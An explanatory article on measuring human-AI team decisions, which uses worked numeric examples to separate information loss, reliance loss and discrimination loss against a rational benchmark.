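# Separating reliance loss from information loss in human-AI decisions

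## What is a human-AI team's decision quality compared with?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person receives a recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a chest X-ray with a model's risk score next to it, or a judge sees an estimated risk of re-arrest before ruling on a defendant. Researchers call the person and the system a human-AI team, although usually one person is just reading one piece of advice. This arrangement keeps a human in control. People also hope that the team will decide better than either member would alone, because a physician may notice something that the records leave out, and the model may have learned a pattern from thousands of earlier cases.

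A human-AI team can get a case wrong because the evidence was too weak for anyone to decide it correctly, or because the person used adequate evidence badly, for instance by following the AI in the wrong cases. Training the person does not improve weak evidence, and a new data source may do little for someone who already misuses the available data. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the team's performance with the best anyone could have done with the same evidence.

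### The human alone and the AI alone

Most experiments use simpler standards. One is the performance of the person working without the AI, and a stricter one is the performance of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. A team that beats both shows complementary performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human-AI synergy" and uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the unaided person.

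Whether a human-AI team counts as a success can depend on what it is compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In classifying bird photographs, the humans alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. The AI's advice raised the review readers' accuracy by 14 points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

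The hotel review result is closer to the average. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in units of standard deviation. They did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), and the gap was slightly larger on tasks where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = -0.27). Teams did better than the stronger party when that was the human (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = -0.54).

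A newer synthesis by the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), covers only generative AI. It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found the same pattern. Teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = -0.35, 95% confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to -0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. The direction seems more reliable, because the two syntheses found it in almost entirely separate sets of studies.

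Comparing a team with its members doesn't show how well the team could have done. A team that performs only as well as its AI may have had nothing to gain from the human's judgement, or it may have missed a large gain.

### The decision problem

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) works out a ceiling of this kind for experiments on charts, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends it to AI advice. Both papers start from a decision problem as defined in statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

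Wu and colleagues use the example of a parking lot before a cold night. The decision is whether to salt the lot, and the unknown outcome is whether the temperature will drop below freezing. A payoff, also called a scoring rule, assigns points to each combination of decision and outcome. In this example, a correct decision loses no points, salting on a mild night loses 10, and leaving the lot unsalted on a freezing night loses 100.

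The signal is anything the decision-maker observes beforehand that may bear on the outcome. Here it is a forecast chart. The chart always shows an expected low of 5°C. It also shows the forecast's uncertainty, as a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often. The joint distribution is the probability of every combination of signal and outcome. The first two rows below give it in full.

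| Standard deviation on the chart | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of this chart and no frost | 0.24845 | 0.23805 | 0.2236 | 0.2103 |
| Probability of this chart and frost | 0.00155 | 0.01195 | 0.0264 | 0.0397 |
| Chance of frost, given this chart | 0.6% | 4.8% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Better decision | leave | leave | salt | salt |

Bayes' rule produces the third row from the first two:

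P(outcome | signal) = P(signal and outcome) / P(signal)

For the 4° chart that is 0.0264 / (0.0264 + 0.2236), or 10.6%. Before seeing any chart, the decision-maker's belief in frost is the sum of the second row, 8.0%. This is the prior; the updated figure is the posterior. (In Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, the printed formula has the probability of the outcome in the denominator. That is a slip.)

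The posterior and the payoff together settle the decision. At a 10.6% chance of frost, leaving the lot alone costs 10.6 points on average and salting it costs about 8.9, so salting wins. At 4.8% the costs are 4.8 and 9.5, and leaving it wins. The break-even point is 1/11, or about 9%. (Wu and colleagues put it at 10%, which changes none of the four decisions.)

Sometimes the decision is itself a probability, as when a study asks participants how likely a defendant is to be re-arrested. Researchers then want a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which people maximise their expected payoff by reporting what they truly believe. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) shows that any payoff has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores the best decision under the reported belief. A study that asks only for a probability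 of frost can therefore also use the parking-lot payoffs.

### The rational benchmark and two kinds of baseline

Imagine a decision-maker who knows the joint distribution, sees the signal, applies Bayes' rule and takes the best decision every time. Their expected payoff is the rational benchmark, R:

R = average over signals of [ the highest expected payoff of any decision, given that signal ]

For the parking lot, R is -5.69. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would score 0. Someone who saw no chart would have to make the same decision every night, and the best choice would be never to salt. This scores -7.96, the no-information payoff, compared with -9.20 for always salting.

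With AI advice, the signals are the features of the case, the AI's recommendation and the human's first judgement. The first judgement counts as a signal because it may contain information that the AI lacks. Experimenters can observe it by having participants answer every case alone before they see any advice.

More signals can never lower R, since a rational decision-maker can ignore them. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) set up the same problem in terms of losses instead of points and conclude that AI advice cannot make a fully rational decision-maker worse off on average.

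Evaluating a team requires one more reference point, the better of always following the AI and always following the human. This is the rational baseline, and a team has to beat it to show complementary performance. The papers, however, use the same symbol and name for different quantities. Wu and colleagues use R∅ (R with the empty-set sign as a subscript) and "rational baseline" for the no-information payoff. The 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues uses both for the better of the two advisers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, return to Wu and colleagues' meaning, as does the 2025 paper on information complementarities, which writes R(∅).

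The clash arises because the 2024 paper applies the old formula to a new task. The decision-maker now chooses whether to submit the human's answer or the AI's, rather than choosing an answer directly. Without any signal about the individual case, the best available policy is to pick one adviser and always submit their answer.

The new task also narrows the benchmark a little, because it allows only the human's first judgement or the AI's proposal. If a question has four possible answers, a real person might choose one that is neither of these, which the benchmark excludes. With two possible answers, the restriction does not lower the benchmark, provided the answers on which the human and AI agree are right more often than wrong.

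The two quantities can be far apart, in either direction. Suppose that 95 of 100 patients are healthy and each correct diagnosis earns a point. Declaring everybody healthy earns 95. A doctor and an AI who each find some of the sick patients, at the price of false alarms, might earn 90 apiece. A team that scored 92 would then show complementary performance and still do worse than a rule that never looks at a patient. (One point per correct answer is a poor payoff for this problem, because it makes a missed disease no worse than a false alarm. The benchmark is only as sensible as the payoff behind it.)

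Wu and colleagues point out that people who score above the no-information payoff must have got something useful from the signal. If they score below it, we cannot rule out from the scores alone that they got nothing useful.

### A running example with 100 cases

In an invented example, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases with two possible answers, and each correct final decision earns one point. They agree on 60 cases and are right on 54 of them. They disagree on the other 40. The AI reports high confidence on 20 of these and is right on 80% of them. It reports low confidence on the other 20 and is right on 30% of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, the person is right in every disagreement where the AI is wrong.

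| | Cases | AI right | Human right | Best choice | Points from best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | 60 | 54 | 54 | the shared answer | 54 |
| Disagree, AI confidence high | 20 | 16 | 4 | the AI's answer | 16 |
| Disagree, AI confidence low | 20 | 6 | 14 | the human's answer | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 72 | | 84 |

The human alone scores 72 and the AI alone 76, so the rational baseline is 76. The rational benchmark uses the better answer in each row. Where the two agree, their shared answer is right nine times in ten, and there is no reason to depart from it. On a high-confidence disagreement, the posterior probability that the AI is right is 16/20, so its answer scores 0.8 points on average and the human's 0.2. On a low-confidence disagreement, the human's answer scores 0.7 on average and the AI's 0.3. The rational benchmark is therefore 54 + 16 + 14 = 84.

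This assumes that the rates are the same whichever answer the AI gives, and that nothing else about a case helps tell right answers from wrong ones. If each of the two answers is also correct in half of the cases, the no-information payoff is 50.

A team in this example shows complementary performance if it scores above 76, and no team can expect to score more than 84. Combining the human and the AI can therefore add at most 8 points to the score of the better one. Guo and colleagues call this difference the value of rational complementation. It depends on the confidence reports, because without them the best policy would be to follow the AI in every disagreement, and R would fall to 76.

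Even the rational decision-maker misses 16 of the 100 points. This is the information loss, the payoff of knowing the outcome minus R. Ten of the 16 come from disagreements: 4 cases where the AI was confident and wrong, and 6 where it was unsure and right. The other 6 are errors that the human and the AI share, and no signal marks those cases out from the 54 on which the pair was right. No decision rule can recover any of the 16 from these signals. A further test or a better model might, because it would change the signals and with them the benchmark. In the parking lot, by the same definition, the information loss is 5.69 points. (Wu and colleagues use the words "information loss" for something else, the value that disappears when one chart shows less of the data than another. A chart that gave only the expected low of 5°C would lose 100% in their sense, since it looks the same every night.)

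The remaining gap is between R and the behavioural performance, B, the expected payoff of the decisions people actually made with the advice. This gap is recoverable in principle, and the 2024 framework divides it into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong cases.

### Why hindsight is the wrong standard

Many studies count correct decisions and treat every error as a failure, so they would count all 16 of the team's wrong answers against it. Guo and colleagues criticize this practice in the 2025 paper and argue for scoring decisions against the best that people could have achieved with the information available at the time.

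With the payoffs from that same paper, suppose someone loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. At a 40% chance of rain, they lose 40 points on average if they leave the umbrella at home and 30 if they take it. Taking it is therefore the right decision, even though it will look like a mistake on the 60% of such days that stay dry. Hullman and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a study should judge participants by whether their choice maximised the expected payoff, not by whether it rained.

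The same confusion can arise in studies of reliance on AI. Guo and colleagues (2024) report that appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting an AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. In the running example, a person who met that standard would get all 40 disagreements right and score 94, but no strategy based on the available signals has an expected score that high. A researcher who applied the definition to a person using the best possible strategy would record 4 cases of over-reliance and 6 of under-reliance, even though the person relied on the AI as well as the signals allowed. Those 10 cases are the 10 points of information loss on the disagreements.

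### Why the benchmark does not require rational people

R is the maximum expected payoff over every possible way of turning the signals into a decision. These ways include gut feelings and coin flips, so neither can have a higher expected payoff than R. The benchmark doesn't depend on people computing posteriors from a joint distribution, which nobody does while reading an X-ray. Wu and colleagues compare their method to ideal observer analysis in the study of perception, where researchers measure human eyesight against an upper limit set by the best detector that the available light would permit.

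A shortfall from R is therefore room for improvement, but it doesn't necessarily reflect bad reasoning, because the rational decision-maker knows the joint distribution and the participants may not. In the running example, a person who hasn't been told that low-confidence advice is right only 30% of the time would need feedback on many cases to work out the strategy that earns 84. Participants in real experiments often lack such information. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to identify the best decision.

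The ceiling can also be too low, because it is computed only from the signals the researcher has recorded. Guo and colleagues note in their paper on explanations that people may have private information that is not in the data. A physician who notices that a patient looks exhausted, when no record mentions it, could in principle beat a benchmark computed without that signal. Including the physician's first judgement as a signal partly fixes this, because it captures what they noticed to the extent that it affected that judgement. But if the exhaustion did not change the first diagnosis and tipped the decision only after the AI disagreed, the computed R leaves it out and is too low an estimate of what the team could have achieved.

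## How is the team's loss split into parts?

To split the gap between the rational benchmark and a team's actual score, a researcher needs a standard for when following the AI is a mistake. The usual standard of appropriate reliance is to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Even the rational agent in the running example makes 10 errors by that standard.

The standard can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose that a person in the running example follows the AI on 14 of the 20 high-confidence disagreements and 14 of the 20 low-confidence ones, and that within each group their choice is unrelated to whether the AI is right. On average they score 54 points on the agreed cases, 12.4 on the high-confidence disagreements (14 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) and 8.4 on the low-confidence ones (14 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.7). Their total is 74.8, while the AI alone scores 76, so they seem to follow it too little.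 Yet they accept 12.6 of the 18 wrong recommendations and reject only 6.6 of the 22 right ones, so they also seem to follow it too much. In their 2024 paper on reliance, Guo and colleagues point to published studies that reach both conclusions, finding that teams do worse than the AI alone and attributing most of the loss to accepting bad advice.

### Grading by outcome or by strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard "outcome-graded reliance" and proposes "strategy-graded reliance" instead. Under the proposed standard, a person should accept the AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to perform better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

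One objection to grading reliance by outcome is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. Another is that identical cases can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants have exactly the same features, and the AI predicts that each is unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, relying on the AI was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although no lender could have told them apart.

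Teams with very different accuracy can also get the same mark under outcome grading. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50%, and their AI only 10%, but its explanations let both of them tell exactly when it is right. Each takes the AI's answer in those cases and otherwise uses their own. Avery's team is then right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake's 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as appropriate even if the person then gives a different wrong answer. Measured against a rational benchmark, both use their signals as well as possible, and the 27-point gap between the teams is a difference in information loss, because Blake's own judgement is a weaker signal than Avery's.

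Still, outcome grading is easier to apply because it requires only a record of the advice, the decision and the outcome. Strategy grading also requires an estimate of how likely the AI was to be right, given what the person could see. The two standards agree whenever the person can check the answer. Fok and Weld describe an AI that says a maze has a way through and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path, and if it is valid, the AI is certainly right. (An invalid path proves less, since the maze may have another way through.) A person predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested has no comparable way to check the AI's answer, so the two standards can disagree.

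Strategy grading also has a gap, because "expected performance" depends on what information goes into the expectation. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. Someone who knows only the past accuracy of the person and the AI should always follow the more accurate one, which can never produce complementary performance. Someone who also looks at the case can do better, as when an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in a snowy landscape. A person can also use the recommendation itself, for example by accepting positive answers from an AI that rarely gives false positives and checking only the negative ones. Each set of information gives a different definition of appropriate reliance, and Fok and Weld don't settle on one. They also warn that a person with poor estimates of the two accuracies may follow the strategy and still lower the team's performance.

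### Measures that use the first judgement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, keep outcome grading but fix a different problem. If someone's final answer matches the AI's, they may have followed it, or they may have reached the same answer by themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer each case twice, before and after seeing the advice, and they leave out the cases where the first answer already agrees with the AI. Two rates describe the rest:

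Relative AI reliance = how often the person switches to the AI's answer, when they were wrong at first and the AI is right

Relative self-reliance = how often the person keeps their own answer, when they were right at first and the AI is wrong

The person in the running example has a relative AI reliance of 70% (15.4 of 22 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 30% (5.4 of 18). The rational agent has 73% (16 of 22) and 78% (14 of 18). Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that 100% on both is only a theoretical goal, since some of an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them. But they don't work out what is attainable. They say that reliance is appropriate if the team outperforms both the human and the AI alone, so in the running example scores of 77 and 84 would both pass.

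The two rates are most useful together. A person who follows the AI at random on 70% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 70% and a relative self-reliance of about 30%. The sum is about 100% however often a person follows the AI at random. Only a sum above 100% shows that someone follows right advice more often than wrong advice. The person in the running example has a sum of exactly 100%.

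This changes how to read an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which about 200 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, though it was 86% accurate on the full task. Participants who saw no explanations accepted right advice 29.6% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which is about what would happen if they had followed the AI at random. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take this group's relative self-reliance of 71.9%, the rate at which it rejected wrong advice, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, which saw the words that had influenced the AI, accepted right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This group seems to have had some ability to tell right advice from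 wrong, though the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Later experiments, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), have used the same two rates. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the important features. They also had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. We would expect this pattern if examples mainly made people follow the AI more.

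If an AI is usually right, people can raise their overall score just by following it more often, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised outcome-graded appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice (p = .387). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell the two apart.

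### The choice between two recommendations

Guo and colleagues grade a person's strategy precisely by comparing the person with a rational agent who sees the same signals. In their framework, a human recommender gives a first judgement, an AI recommender gives another, and a decision-maker chooses which of the two to submit. In most experiments the same person is both the human recommender and the decision-maker.

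Guo and colleagues call the decision-maker's choice a derived task, and it differs from the original as follows.

| | Original task | Derived task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Which answer to give | Whether to submit the human's answer or the AI's |
| Signals | The case and the AI's recommendation | The case, the AI's recommendation and the human's first judgement |
| Payoff | The points for the answer given | The points for the recommendation submitted |

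The framework assumes that the person looks at the AI's recommendation before deciding. In Guo and colleagues' 2024 conference version, the person also had to make a prediction before seeing the AI's. The September 2025 revision requires only that the person could make their own prediction, using some inner model of how cases and outcomes arise. Both assumptions keep the reliance measure meaningful. A person who never looks at the advice will often disagree with it, but that disagreement isn't evidence of how they weigh it.

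The revision also removes the AI's explanation from the list of signals. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation is only a garbling of the case features and the AI's recommendation, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome beyond what those two contain. A rational agent would make the same decision without it, so an explanation can't raise the benchmark, though it can still help real people get closer to that benchmark. This argument only works if the recorded signals include everything behind the explanation. In the running example, nothing else about a case shows when the AI is likely to be wrong, so its confidence report has to count as a separate signal.

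The reliance level, written γ, is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when the two recommendations differ:

γ = P(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's first judgement)

Cases where the person and the AI agree are excluded, as they are from Schemmer and colleagues' rates, because the final answer can't show whom the person followed. The appropriate reliance level is the rational agent's level. In the running example, the rational agent follows the AI on 20 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate level is 50%. The person follows it on 28, a level of 70%, and so over-relies. In this framework, over-reliance describes a person's overall rate, so accepting wrong advice once isn't enough to establish it.

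How often someone follows the AI doesn't by itself show how much harm a wrong rate does. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case of a human and an AI who both know nothing about the outcome. Following the AI always, never or half the time then earns about the same, so it would be misleading to criticise someone for having the wrong rate. Following the AI when it is slightly less likely than the human to be right is also a smaller mistake than following it when it is much less likely to be right, but each counts as one error. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how many points the team loses by following the AI at the wrong rate.

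Treating a decision as a choice between two recommendations does not suit some tasks. When the answer is a price or a probability, people often settle on a value between their own estimate and the AI's, so they follow neither. Guo and colleagues leave an extension to such tasks for future work.

### The best score at a given reliance level

To measure the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, Guo and colleagues introduce the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rm. This is the best expected score of a rational agent who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but can choose in which cases to follow it.

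The calculation starts with the AI's expected advantage on each disagreement:

advantage = expected payoff of the AI's answer − expected payoff of the human's answer, given the signals

In the running example, the advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on a high-confidence disagreement and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on a low-confidence one. The agent ranks the disagreements from largest advantage to smallest and accepts the AI's recommendation from the top of the list until the quota is full. No other choice of cases can give a higher score, because swapping an accepted case for one further down the list cannot raise it.

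If the agent never follows the AI, the score is 72, the same as the human's alone. Each acceptance then adds its advantage:

Rm(γ) = score of always following the human + sum of the advantages on the accepted disagreements

For a reliance level of 70%, the agent has to accept 28 recommendations. The first 20 are the high-confidence ones and add 0.6 each. The other 8 are low-confidence disagreements and subtract 0.4 each. So Rm is 72 + 12 − 3.2 = 80.8.

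(The ranking has to leave out the cases of agreement. The written procedure and pseudocode that Guo and colleagues print rank all of a participant's cases together. Agreed cases have an advantage of zero, so they would come between the good and the bad disagreements, and the agent could use up the 8 surplus acceptances on them for free. In the running example this would give an Rm of 84 and make the over-reliance look costless. The definition of the reliance level, which covers only disagreements, gives 80.8.)

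The ranking also makes Rm concave in the reliance level, because the agent accepts the best cases first and each further acceptance adds no more than the one before it. Rm rises as long as the next case has a positive advantage and falls once the next advantage is negative. It peaks at the appropriate reliance level, where it equals R. In the running example, Rm rises from 72 at a level of 0% to 84 at 50%, then falls to 76 at 100%. Following the AI on one case too few lowers Rm by 0.6 points from its peak, compared with 0.4 points for one case too many.

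The peak in this example is a sharp corner, because the advantage jumps from +0.6 to −0.4 with nothing in between. Real signals usually come in finer grades. Guo and colleagues plot the ranked advantages for each experiment they reanalyse, and the appropriate reliance level is where the plotted curve crosses zero. Let D be the number of disagreements and a(γ) the advantage of the case at position γ in the ranking. Then:

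slope of Rm at γ = D × a(γ)

If the advantage falls smoothly through zero, the slope at the peak is zero as well, and Rm is nearly flat on both sides of it. The loss from a slightly wrong rate is approximately:

R − Rm ≈ ½ × D × s × (γ − appropriate level)²

where s is the speed at which the advantage falls as one moves down the ranking. Suppose the AI's chance of being right on the 40 disagreements declined evenly from 75% to 25%, so that its advantage declined from +0.5 to −0.5. The appropriate level would again be 50%, and s would be 1. A reliance level of 60% would cost only 0.2 points and a level of 70% only 0.8, a quarter of the 3.2 points in the running example. The cases that someone with a slightly wrong rate gets wrong are the ones where the AI and the human are about equally good, so it hardly matters whom they follow. A study can therefore find that people clearly over-rely on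 an AI and still find very little reliance loss.

Because of this shape, averaging participants' reliance levels before calculating Rm can hide reliance loss. Suppose half of the participants always follow the AI and half never do. Their average reliance level is 50%, and Rm at that level is 84, which suggests that they have no reliance loss. But the two groups' own Rm values are 76 and 72, an average of 74, so participants lose an average of 10 points because their reliance rates are wrong. Guo and colleagues avoid this mistake by matching the rational agent to each participant separately.

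Rm is also much lower than what hindsight would allow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy a team could have at each rate of following the AI. The top of that range reaches 100% if people override exactly the recommendations that turn out to be wrong. In the running example, the unattainable score of 94 requires following the AI on exactly the 22 disagreements where it is right. At the same reliance level, 22 of 40, Rm is only 83.2, because the rational agent can rank cases by confidence but can't see the outcomes.

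### The split in the running example

With R, Rm and B in hand, the recoverable loss divides into two parts. Reliance loss is R − Rm, the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is Rm − B, the points lost by following it on the wrong cases. Together with the information loss from the previous section, they account for everything that separates the team from a perfect score:

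payoff of knowing the outcome − B = information loss + reliance loss + discrimination loss

For the person who follows the AI on 14 cases of each kind, the information loss is 100 − 84 = 16 points, the reliance loss is 84 − 80.8 = 3.2 points, and the discrimination loss is 80.8 − 74.8 = 6.0 points. These add up to the team's total loss of 100 − 74.8 = 25.2 points.

The split also resolves the contradiction over whether this person followed the AI too much or too little. They follow it too often, but this accounts for only 3.2 points of their loss. About two-thirds of their recoverable loss comes from which cases they follow it on. Of their 19.2 errors on the disagreements, 10 are information loss that even the rational agent would incur.

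Other people in the same situation would have different splits. The information loss is 16 for all of them.

| AI followed on high / low confidence | Reliance level | B | Rm | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 0 (rational agent) | 50% | 84.0 | 84.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 / 14 | 70% | 74.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 20 / 8 | 70% | 80.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 / 10 | 50% | 74.0 | 84.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
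| 8 / 0 | 20% | 76.8 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 20 / 20 | 100% | 76.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

The person who follows the AI on 10 cases of each kind has the appropriate reliance level but the lowest score in the table. That level is appropriate only for someone who can tell the two kinds of cases apart. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, even if they never look at a case, because there is only one way to choose the cases at a reliance level of 100%. A zero in the last column therefore doesn't prove that a person is good at judging the AI.

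Discrimination loss and information loss can look the same in the raw data, since both appear as accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. But only discrimination loss can be recovered with the signals already available. The person who follows the AI on 14 high-confidence and 14 low-confidence disagreements could use the confidence report they already have to move 6 acceptances from low-confidence to high-confidence cases. Each move would gain 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 point on average, for a total of 6.0 points, which is the discrimination loss. Rearranging acceptances cannot recover the 4 points that the rational agent loses on high-confidence disagreements, because the 4 cases where the AI is wrong look just like the 16 where it is right.

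New evidence would change the split. Suppose a further test flagged those 4 cases. R would rise from 84 to 88, and the information loss would fall to 12. If the person ignored the test, they would still score 74.8 and the total loss would still be 25.2, but their reliance loss would now be 4.8 and their discrimination loss 8.4. A loss is unrecoverable only relative to a particular set of signals, so anyone who reports the split should also report which signals they counted.

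Discrimination loss also includes some mistakes that don't involve choosing between the human and the AI. If the person overturned the shared answer on 2 of the 60 agreed cases, they would lose 1.6 points on average, because shared answers are right nine times in ten. Their reliance level and Rm would stay the same, so the 1.6 points would count as discrimination loss. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their measures, reasoning that overturning an answer both parties gave is hardly a matter of reliance.

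### Dividing by the value of rational complementation

Guo and colleagues define both losses as fractions of the value of rational complementation, which is R minus the rational baseline:

normalised reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − rational baseline)

normalised discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − rational baseline)

In the running example, the denominator is 84 − 76 = 8. The person who follows the AI on 14 cases of each kind has a normalised reliance loss of 0.40 and a normalised discrimination loss of 0.75.

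Normalising removes the units, which makes it easier to compare studies with different payoffs. If the experimenter paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one point, the reliance loss would be $1.60 and the denominator $4, but the ratio would still be 0.40. The two ratios sum to exactly 1 when the team only matches the rational baseline, so a sum below 1 means complementary performance. Here the sum is 1.15 because the team scores 1.2 points less than the AI alone.

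The ratios become unstable when the human and the AI have little to add to each other. Suppose the AI in the running example were right on 9 of the 20 low-confidence disagreements instead of 6. The AI alone would then score 79 and R would be 81, so the denominator would be only 2. The person who follows the AI on 14 cases of each kind would score 76.0, with an Rm of 80.2. Their discrimination loss would fall from 6.0 points to 4.2, since it matters less which cases they choose, but the normalised figure would rise from 0.75 to 2.1. Someone who compared only the ratios would wrongly conclude that this person's discrimination loss had almost tripled. If the AI were right on 10 of the 20, R would equal the rational baseline, so the denominator would be zero and the ratios would be undefined.

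A small denominator also magnifies measurement error. If the denominator could be off by one point either way, a discrimination loss of 6.0 points over a denominator of 8 gives a ratio between 0.67 and 0.86, while a loss of 4.2 points over a denominator of 2 gives a ratio between 1.4 and 4.2. Guo and colleagues had a small denominator in one of the experiments they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, because the AI was so much better than the participants that R was only marginally above the score of the AI alone. In such cases, the losses in points are easier to interpret than the ratios.

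## How much is each signal worth?

The rational benchmark counts all the signals together. In the running example it is 84 points, but this total doesn't show how much comes from the AI's answer, the person's first judgement or the AI's confidence report. A hospital needs a value for each signal if it is choosing between two models or deciding whether to keep a confidence display that its doctors seem to ignore.

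### Information value

In their 2025 paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues define the information value of a signal V as the amount by which it raises the rational agent's expected payoff:

IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

A signal V is worth R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the rational benchmark for someone who sees only V and R(∅) is the no-information payoff. V can be one signal or several. In the parking-lot example, the forecast chart is worth −5.69 − (−7.96) = 2.27 points. In the running example, where the no-information payoff is 50, the first judgement is worth 22 points, the AI's answer 26, and all the signals together 34.

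Experimenters can calculate how much a signal is worth before recruiting anyone. Wu and colleagues imagine paying participants $1 per night plus one cent for each point. A rational participant who never looks at the chart earns 92.0 cents a night on average, and one who reads it perfectly earns 94.3 cents. The 2.3-cent difference gives participants little incentive to study the chart, so a low score in such an experiment might just reflect a lack of effort.

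With two common payoffs, information value turns into a familiar statistical quantity, as Amin and colleagues point out. Under squared error it is the reduction in the variance of the outcome Y:

IV(V) = Var(Y) − average of Var(Y | V)

Log loss penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under log loss, the value of a signal is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other.

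The choice of payoff matters a lot. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would lose nothing under any of these payoffs, so we can measure how much of the gap between no information and perfect foresight the frost chart closes. It closes 29% with the parking-lot payoffs (2.27 of 7.96 points), about 10% under log loss (0.038 of 0.40 bits), and 4.5% under squared error (0.0033 of 0.0732). A statement like "this chart provides 29% of the possible information value" therefore means little unless it specifies the payoff.

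### Reading decisions as a signal

A signal's information value doesn't depend on whether anybody uses it. To find out what a person could still gain from a signal, we also need to know what they have already gained from it, which nobody can observe directly. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the person's decisions as another signal. They reason that any information a person uses should eventually show up as variation in their decisions. They give the decisions to the rational agent, who knows how often each decision occurs with each outcome, and calculate R(D), the best payoff the agent could earn from the decisions D alone.

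The agent can learn from the decisions without copying them. Suppose someone in the parking-lot example mistakenly takes a narrow spread as a sign of a cold night, so they salt on the 2° and 3° charts but not on the 4° and 5° ones. They score −11.5, which is worse than never salting. But an agent who saw only their decisions and knew about their habit would do the opposite every time and score −5.69, the full benchmark, so the decisions contain all the useful information in the chart.

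In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues then ask how much a signal would add to an agent's decisions. They call this the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V together) − R(D)

(The 2024 workshop paper calls the same quantity "information gain" and writes it as γ, which is also the symbol for the reliance level in the paper on reliance.)

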